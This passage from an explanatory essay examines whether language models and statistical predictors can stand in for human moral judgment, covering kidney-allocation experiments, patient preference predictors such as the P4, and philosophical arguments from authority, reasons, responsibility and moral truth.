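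A second experiment used the eight kinds of patient from Freedman and colleagues' survey, which differed in age, drinking and past cancer. Each model judged every pair 30 times. The models' rankings matched people's for the top two and bottom two kinds of patient, but often not for the middle four. People had slightly favoured a healthy young heavy drinker over a healthy old light drinker. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several others reversed that order. The two DeepSeek models gave age more weight than people did and put it above everything else. They ranked even a young heavy drinker with a past cancer above a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank, while people had ranked the 70-year-old higher.

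Even these priorities were not fixed. In the main experiment, each model could see its earlier answers. When the team removed that record, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku began to put age before drinking. Hiding past answers, which a hospital would probably regard as a technical setting, therefore changed which moral consideration these two models put first.

### Models that rarely flip the coin

Dickerson and colleagues then added the option to flip a coin, which people in the original study had chosen in 30 per cent of their answers. The models almost never chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less often than people had. DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 and both older Gemini models never chose it in the runs at low and high randomness settings.

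To test whether the wording was the reason indecision was rare, the team replaced the coin option with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash somewhat, but indecision remained rare. Increasing the randomness of the output did not produce convincing indecision either. At the highest setting, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the coin almost every time, but they also frequently produced gibberish, so their choice was not good evidence of doubt about the patients.

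A surgeon might read a model's firm answer as evidence that the case is clear. Dickerson and colleagues warn that models that rarely defer may push people towards a decision when they would otherwise hesitate. They suggest showing several plausible recommendations with calibrated frequencies, and recording and reviewing cases where the system abstains.

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The preferences in the table may therefore not hold for current systems, and it is unclear whether models released in 2026 are as reluctant to flip a coin. Gemini 2.5 Pro's consistency suggests that models may be becoming less sensitive to the order of questions. But more consistent answers are not necessarily closer to people's, so each newer model still needs to be compared with human judgments.

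### What training on people's choices repairs

A fairly small amount of fine-tuning helped. The team trained four smaller open models on people's kidney choices, and the accuracy of the most successful, Qwen 3 14B, rose from 58 to 77 per cent on forced choices and from 45 to 66 per cent when people could also flip a coin. Simpler models did about as well, so the language model's general training brought no visible advantage here.

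Fine-tuning brought the models' overall pattern of choices closer to people's. The models favoured lighter drinkers more often, as people do, and began to flip coins, which none had done before. But they mostly flipped coins in the wrong cases, so an administrator who checked only the totals would wrongly conclude that the models had learned when to flip one.

Dickerson and colleagues also tested whether a model could imitate a particular person without retraining. They put 20 of a person's choices into the prompt, told the model to represent that person's values, and asked it to predict the person's other 20 choices. The table shows the percentage of forced choices predicted correctly by four of the models and by two simple models fitted to the same 20 choices.

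| Model | Without the person's choices | With 20 of them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 64 |
| Decision tree | – | 77 |
| Small neural network | – | 82 |

The two simple models show that 20 choices contain a lot of information about a person's priorities. The language models were given the same information but mostly failed to use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, but was still far behind a decision tree that a laptop can fit in a moment. For a surgeon who wants a copy of his own judgment about patients with a few listed features, the older, simpler models are better on this evidence, as well as cheaper and easier to inspect.

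### Simulating particular people

A language model may predict a person's answers better when it has richer information about them. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues held two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, gave each transcript to a language model, and had it answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched about 69 per cent of people's answers, while people matched about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 85 per cent that Park and colleagues report.

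Comparing a model with people's own consistency is fairer than comparing it with perfection, but the resulting percentage is easy to misread. A score of 85 per cent means that the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as people matched their own when asked again, not that they got 85 per cent of the answers right. A model that always predicts a person's usual answer can score above 100 per cent, so a score of 100 per cent would not mean a perfect copy.

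The success of these simulations is compatible with the failure of the kidney ones. A two-hour conversation about someone's life is likely to touch on the attitudes that general surveys measure, but much less likely to reveal how many drinks a day would outweigh a second child in a kidney decision. Anyone who wanted to simulate a surgeon's kidney decisions would have to interview the surgeon about those decisions and then test the simulation on kidney cases, even if it scored well on general attitudes.

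### Finding the facts that matter

In all the kidney experiments, researchers chose which facts to show. A real medical record is many pages long, most of them morally irrelevant, and a judge has to find the few lines that matter. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models, and found that very few tested whether models could pick out the morally relevant facts.

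| What the paper did | Number of papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
| Asked the model to justify its verdicts | 33 | 48% |
| Checked whether verdicts were consistent | 28 | 41% |
| Tested how the model weighed the relevant facts | 23 | 33% |
| Checked whether verdicts were within reasonable bounds | 10 | 15% |
| Tested whether the model knew when it needed more information | 3 | 4% |

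Snoswell and colleagues judged that only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information and required them to extract the morally relevant details. They also object to scoring verdicts against a single correct answer, since reasonable people can disagree about moral questions. That is a good objection to tests of whether a model is a wise adviser. But a stand-in has to predict what certain people would judge, so those people's answers are the right standard, as long as the test records how they divide and not only the majority's choice.

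Two people who co-wrote the survey worked with Kilov and colleagues on experiments meant to fill these gaps. They gave six language models and 22 members of the public short moral scenarios and asked them to list the relevant features, weight them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and name any further information they would want. Other members of the public then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research and 590 of these assessors.

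On the published scenarios, every model did at least as well as the human respondents on every task. GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features. Its advantage in a Bradley-Terry model was 0.33, so an assessor would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time. Four of the six models were also significantly better than people at naming missing information, though this advantage was also modest, with assessors preferring their answers about 54 or 55 per cent of the time.

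In the second experiment, the researchers wrote new scenarios that no model could have seen in training. They removed morally loaded words and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. The models' advantage in finding relevant features disappeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the human respondents on the published scenarios, but it won only about 41 per cent of comparisons with them on the new ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than people, and the other three models did about as well as people. None of the six differed reliably from people in giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion, so the weakness was mainly in identifying the relevant features and judging how much they mattered.

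The comparison between the two experiments is suggestive, but other factors may have affected it. The researchers picked the best human answer for each scenario by hand, so the human standard was higher than a typical person would reach and may have differed between the experiments. They also used GPT-4o to rewrite the new scenarios, which may have favoured GPT-4o over its rivals. The assessors came mainly from North America in the first experiment and from Britain in the second.

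### Better than lay judges, by what measure?

The strongest results in favour of language models come from studies in which people compare the quality of moral answers. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*. A tired surgeon could get a clear, well-organised argument about two patients within seconds, and many people would think it at least as good as an expert's.

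These studies measure what readers think of an answer, and readers may reward fluency. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced their assessors. In their second experiment, assessors rated answers from professional philosophers no higher than answers from the public. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't help with such scenarios, or assessors can't recognise the help it gives. If the second explanation is right, their preference for a model's answer is also weak evidence that the model reasons well. On average, 72 to 73 per cent of assessors agreed on which answer was better. That is not far above chance, because with about a dozen assessors per comparison, the larger side would average a little over 60 per cent even if everyone guessed.

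Giving good moral advice is also different from accurately predicting people's judgments. Kilov and colleagues compare moral judgment with arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes. Conversely, a model could predict most people's judgments poorly because its moral advice is better than theirs. Favourable ratings therefore support using a language model as an adviser whose arguments the surgeon can assess, but they are no evidence that it can predict how the surgeon or the public would decide.

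Naming missing information may be the most useful of these abilities for kidney allocation. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at it than people even on the new scenarios, where it was worse at finding the relevant facts. A hospital could have a language model read a draft survey or a patient's record and list what a judge might still want to know, such as the age of a dependent. Useful suggestions would reach the judges before they decide, and useless ones would take only a few seconds to dismiss.

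## What an accurate prediction would still not supply

If a model always picked the patient whom the surgeon, or the public, would have picked, most of the problems described so far would disappear, because they are ways in which a prediction can be wrong. Critics could still object that a correct prediction has no authority, provides no reasons to the people it affects, leaves nobody taking responsibility, and doesn't show that the decision is right.

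### A predicted vote is not a vote

If a perfect model named the winner of next month's election, officials still could not cancel the election and swear the winner in. The argument behind this reaction has three premises:

1. Some decisions are legitimate only if certain people authorise them, as voters authorise a government and patients authorise their own treatment.
2. People authorise a decision by doing something, such as voting or signing a consent form.
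3. A prediction that people would do this, however accurate, is not something they have done.

A decision based only on a prediction of people's moral judgments therefore lacks those people's authority, even if they would have given it. Robinson notes a related objection to systems that predict the outcome of a fair procedure, such as combining people's moral judgments, without carrying the procedure out. She expects many people to feel uneasy about being subject to such a system.

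The best reply is that people can authorise the prediction itself. A surgeon can tell his hospital to follow the model whenever it can't reach him, and a public body can adopt an allocation policy that uses one. Both are real authorisations, but they cover only the uses that people knew about, and people must be able to withdraw them. If a hospital fitted a model to survey answers without telling the respondents what the model was for, it could not claim that they had authorised its use.

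### Patients who cannot be asked

Some people can no longer authorise anything. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who suffered severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

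In such cases doctors usually rely on a surrogate, often a relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor to help surrogates apply it. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the plan. Researchers would survey many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various imagined situations. A statistical model would then estimate a patient's wishes from the answers of people who resemble the patient.

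The case for the predictor depends on how often surrogates are right. Researchers test this by asking people who can still make their own decisions what they would want in imagined situations, then asking their surrogates to guess the answers. According to Earp and colleagues, surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very distressing.

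In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to build what they call the first proof of concept of such a predictor using machine learning. It was up to 70.6 per cent accurate, which they consider as good as or better than typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy. If surrogates are anywhere near that figure, they clearly do better than guessing, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But an accuracy figure means little unless one knows how far people agree. If 70 per cent of people would refuse a treatment, a predictor that always answered "refuse" would be right 70 per cent of the time.

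Critics of Rid and Wendler's predictor object that even a correct prediction could fail to respect the patient's autonomy. If doctors stop feeding S because most young women with her background would refuse to continue, they are not acting on anything S herself believed. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* states the objection as a requirement that treatment decisions reflect the patient's own values instead of broad correlations with facts such as race or age.

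To meet this objection, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version called the P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. The model might then predict that S would want to continue, even if most women like her would not. Some patients may also object to how a computer infers their wishes, for instance from their social media posts. Earp and colleagues would therefore make the system voluntary and let people choose which material it uses.

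Personal data improve the evidence about what S wanted, but they don't supply her consent. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues imagine a P4 that cites an email from 1990. In it, a man called John tells a friend whose father can't communicate after a stroke that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. They treat the email as relevant but not decisive, which seems right because John was consoling a friend, not giving instructions to his doctors.

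A P4 would also not always aim to predict consent. The philosopher Schwan had asked whether it should predict what the patient would choose or what best fits the patient's values, and Earp and colleagues reply that it should predict what best fits the patient's values. They give the example of a patient who refused intravenous drugs because of a morbid fear of needles, although the drugs would have served his deeper commitments. In their view, a P4 should recommend the drugs. Yet doctors must normally respect a competent patient's refusal even when it seems irrational, so in this case the P4 would recommend a treatment that the patient would have refused.

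Ballantyne and Style, two of the commentators whom Earp and colleagues answer, suggest that a P4 could draft an advance directive, a written statement of the treatment someone would want, while the person can still correct and approve it. This avoids the problem of authority because the approved draft would be the person's own decision. It still requires asking the person, but checking a draft may be easier than writing a directive from scratch, which most people never do.

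For patients who never approved such a draft, the strongest reply to the argument from authority is that nobody can supply what it requires. S can't consent, and her husband's guess is also a prediction. Earp and colleagues add that some patients have no surrogate, so without a predictor the decision might reflect nothing personal to them. This reply doesn't apply to most kidney decisions, because hospitals can ask surgeons and the public about their priorities in advance.

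### Someone who can answer

According to the argument from reasons, people who lose by a serious decision have a right to reasons they can examine and dispute, and a bare prediction of a verdict contains none. A patient who loses out on a kidney might tell the hospital that he stopped drinking ten years ago, or that past drinking should never count. A committee that had chosen the other patient could explain its choice, and might change its mind. A hospital using a model could add the ten years of sobriety to the patient's record and run the model again, but on whether drinking should count at all, its predictions would be evidence only that people do count it.

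Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg partly accept this. They consider opacity a serious problem in medicine because people deserve to know why an AI decided against them, and they prefer models built on features that people recognise as reasons. With such a model, the hospital could show the patient how far his drinking had lowered his score. That would explain the prediction, but somebody would still have to justify giving drinking that much weight.

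Earp and colleagues reply that language models can produce reasons for people to assess. They also doubt that good decisions always need reasons. A family that knows a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery can better respect his wishes, even if nobody knows his reasons. In their earlier paper, they warn against holding a computer to a higher standard than a relative, since many patients can't explain their own preferences either.

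This reply is good for decisions about patients' own treatment, because they may refuse it without justifying themselves. It is much weaker for decisions about kidneys, where the surgeon's preference determines what happens to someone else.

The perfect model might also predict how the committee would respond to each objection. If the patient typed in his argument about drinking, the model would predict whether it would have changed the committee's decision. He would get the right outcome, but the committee members would never hear from the people affected by their views, so they would have less occasion to ask whether those views were fair, or to improve them. A hospital could preserve much of this exchange by letting patients appeal to a panel of people, who would hear only the disputed cases.

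### Who bears the weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that something can be missing even when a decision is correct and well explained. She is concerned with relationships that already carry duties, such as those between doctor and patient or judge and defendant. In her view, doctors and judges owe patients and defendants "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's 1977 term for the respect that people are entitled to simply as human moral agents.

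Susienka's next premise is that a life-changing decision shows this respect only if someone understands what it means for the person affected, endorses it as their own judgment and feels its seriousness. She calls this bearing the moral weight. A computer can't do this, and an official who merely reports the computer's output doesn't. She concludes that the patient or defendant has missed something they deserved, even if human experts would have reached the same decision. Her objection therefore applies even when the machine makes no mistake, unlike the more familiar worry that nobody is accountable when it does.

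Susienka supports the premise about computers with a 2015 argument by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser that moral judgment requires capacities, such as moral imagination, that machines can't have even in principle. She also cites Robert Sparrow's view that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of the person who makes it. A model might give a family a correct prediction of what their surgeon would have said, but it has no experience of facing a family after a patient has died.

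Susienka believes that people who hand over such decisions also lose a chance to develop as moral agents. Following the philosopher John Dewey, she argues that people develop in this way by taking responsibility for their society, and that they may stop seeing themselves as responsible if computers infer their preferences and act on them. She also cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that every statement of what the law requires in a free society raises the question of whether to obey it. Judges keep facing that question when they have to pass sentence in person.

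One of her supporting claims is too strong. She writes that probability gives us no information about an individual case, and that people deserve a judgment about themselves instead of a report about people like them. But doctors also judge by what happened to similar patients, and a patient learns something useful from hearing that nine in ten such patients survive an operation.

The strongest reply to Susienka is that human decisions often lack recognition respect too. A surgeon woken at 3 a.m. can hardly appreciate what his choice means for each patient. If he chooses badly and a patient dies, that patient gains nothing from how seriously he took the choice. People could also take responsibility at other points in the process. A committee could endorse the allocation rule, and a doctor could explain the result to the patient and answer for it.

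Susienka doubts that human supervision is enough. She quotes a 2019 report for the Council of Europe in which Karen Yeung warns that supervisors may be reluctant to intervene and may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for systems they only partly control. A doctor who approves whatever the model recommends would be in this position, but a committee that wrote the rule and can change it would not.

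Susienka allows that automation may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered from biased courts might prefer an AI judge. Her argument therefore identifies a drawback that a hospital should weigh against others. In kidney allocation, this drawback is hard to judge because the surgeon owes both patients the same respect, and the one who loses out may never learn that anyone considered them.

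### From what people judge to what is right

Even an accurate prediction that people would judge a decision right doesn't show that it is right, because people can be wrong. Susienka quotes the philosopher John Harris, who objected to the Moral Machine on the grounds that a preference for sparing one person over another doesn't become moral just because millions share it.

This argument counts just as much against asking people directly, so by itself it is no reason to prefer human input to an accurate prediction of it. Neely (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, adds that nobody expects people to establish the correct moral principles before they act, so it is unreasonable to expect this of machines, and both have to do the best they can. But how good a guide people's judgments are depends on what makes a moral judgment correct, which is a question in metaethics.

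Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. On this view, an accurate prediction of people's judgments is at best evidence of what is right or wrong, and it is only as reliable as those judgments.

On other views, moral truth depends on human responses. The simplest version is that whatever a community approves of is right for that community. An accurate prediction of the community's judgment would settle the matter, and the argument from truth would fail. But this version implies that reformers are wrong until most people agree with them, which is hard to believe. On more plausible versions, what is right depends on what people would approve of under better conditions, for example if they were informed and impartial. An accurate prediction of what people actually say could then still be wrong about what is right, because people might judge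 differently under those conditions.

A third view leaves moral truth aside and holds that a public system should follow public judgment because this is the legitimate way to settle a dispute. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue, for example, that the public pays for public hospitals and so has some right to have its values represented there. The Moral Machine team, quoted by Robinson, argued more practically that even if ethicists agreed on how driverless cars should behave, their work would be useless if citizens disagreed and refused to switch to the cars.

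Appealing to legitimacy answers the argument from truth but strengthens the argument from authority. If public judgment matters because the public has a right to decide, a hospital needs the public's actual decision, not a prediction of it. If it matters only because people have to accept the result, a prediction may be enough. But people would then also have to accept being governed by predictions, and a survey about kidney patients doesn't measure whether they do.

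A hospital can't avoid the problem by choosing the method that assumes least about metaethics. One argument for having a system seek a compromise between people's views is that this doesn't assume moral facts exist. Robinson replies that people also disagree about which method to use, so a ban on contested assumptions would rule out every method. The opposite argument is that a system should treat people's judgments as evidence of moral facts, because nothing is lost if there turn out to be none. Robinson answers that a choice could be rational or irrational even if nothing were morally right or wrong.

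### The case for automating moral decisions

Conitzer (2024) lists reasons for automating moral decisions in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the harms in any of his examples, and he hopes the list will be useful even to opponents of automation. For each reason, he also considers whether human review could limit the damage from bad decisions.

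| Reason to automate | Example | Can people review the decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A car must brake or swerve | Not before they take effect |
| Scale | Choosing who sees a sensitive advertisement | Yes, by checking a sample |
| Complex optimisation | Matching pairs in a kidney exchange | Yes, by comparing them with human solutions |
| Better knowledge of consequences | Designing a new drug | Poorly, if people can't follow the reasons |
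| Transparency of process | Allocating organs or housing | Yes, but overruling them can undo the benefit |
| Poor human judgment | Holding back a drunken late-night email | Sometimes, by asking another person |
| Cost | Choosing which callers to a health hotline reach a human | Yes, by checking a sample |

A small decision can have a moral side. In the email example, someone who has been drinking tries to warn a friend about the man she has just been talking to. The sender will probably regret the message in the morning, but the warning may be justified, so a system that can hold the message back has to weigh the sender's embarrassment against the friend's safety.

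Transparency is the most direct answer to the argument from reasons. A person matching kidney donors with patients may be biased without knowing it, or may take a bribe, and the reasons they give may not be the real ones. Nobody can bribe a computer, and auditors can test it on thousands of invented cases. Conitzer acknowledges that these benefits shrink if officials can overrule the system at will. He suggests allowing an override only if a supermajority of human judges agrees.

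Conitzer's point about optimisation suggests that letting a committee make the final choice may not be enough to keep a human in charge. If a computer proposes sets of kidney swaps for the committee to choose from, it can show only a few, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially. Unless the computer already applies some moral priorities, the best set may never reach the committee.

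Several of these reasons support any fixed procedure, whether or not it predicts what people would judge. A points formula written and published by a committee would be just as fast and as hard to bribe, and it could also guide the search for kidney swaps. Conitzer argues for learning from human judgments because ethics has no widely accepted mathematical framework like the one probability theory provides for uncertainty. Without an agreed formula to program, designers may find that examples of human decisions are the best material available. This supports using people's judgments to write a rule, but it doesn't show that a prediction should replace the people who would approve the rule.

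### Adviser, tie-breaker, default or final decider

How much the four arguments matter depends on what a hospital does with the prediction.

| Role | What happens | Which arguments apply |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A person sees the prediction and then decides | Truth, as with any advice, and the others if the person defers out of habit |
| Tie-breaker | The prediction chooses between options that a person or policy treats as equal | Truth, and the others if the options are not really equal |
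| Default | The prediction takes effect unless someone objects | All four, though less so if the right people have a real chance to object |
| Final decider | The prediction takes effect and nobody judges the case | All four |

Most defenders of preference predictors want them to advise the people making the decision. In a Relias Media article by Stacey Kusterbeck, Sinnott-Armstrong says that surrogates and doctors need not follow such a system blindly but can give its predictions some weight. The surrogate then keeps the authority to decide, can explain the choice and takes responsibility for it.

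Whether tie-breaking is harmless depends on what counts as a tie. Freedman and colleagues used their weights only to choose between solutions with equally many transplants, yet the weights changed which hard-to-match patients received a kidney. A patient who missed out could reasonably ask why age or drinking had decided the matter.

A default is acceptable only if the people with authority can realistically object. S can't, so her relatives would have to object for her. Rahimzadeh, a critic of Earp and colleagues, worries that relatives who disagree with a P4 would feel they had to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, and that families could choose not to see the prediction.

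A system meant to advise can also become the default without anyone deciding that it should. Earp and colleagues warn that language models sound confident whether or not the evidence is good, and suggest that a P4 should show how uncertain its predictions are. Susienka gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. It was meant to be one consideration among several, but she reports that it has frequently been used on its own.

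A prediction is most likely to become the final decision when a patient has no relatives and no written instructions. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes the usual alternative to substituted judgment, which is to choose whatever best promotes the patient's well-being. A doctor who followed that standard alone might overlook what the patient cared about, so a good prediction would be valuable. But the doctor could still weigh it against the patient's medical interests, record the reasons and answer for the choice, so the hospital could treat the prediction as advice even for this patient.
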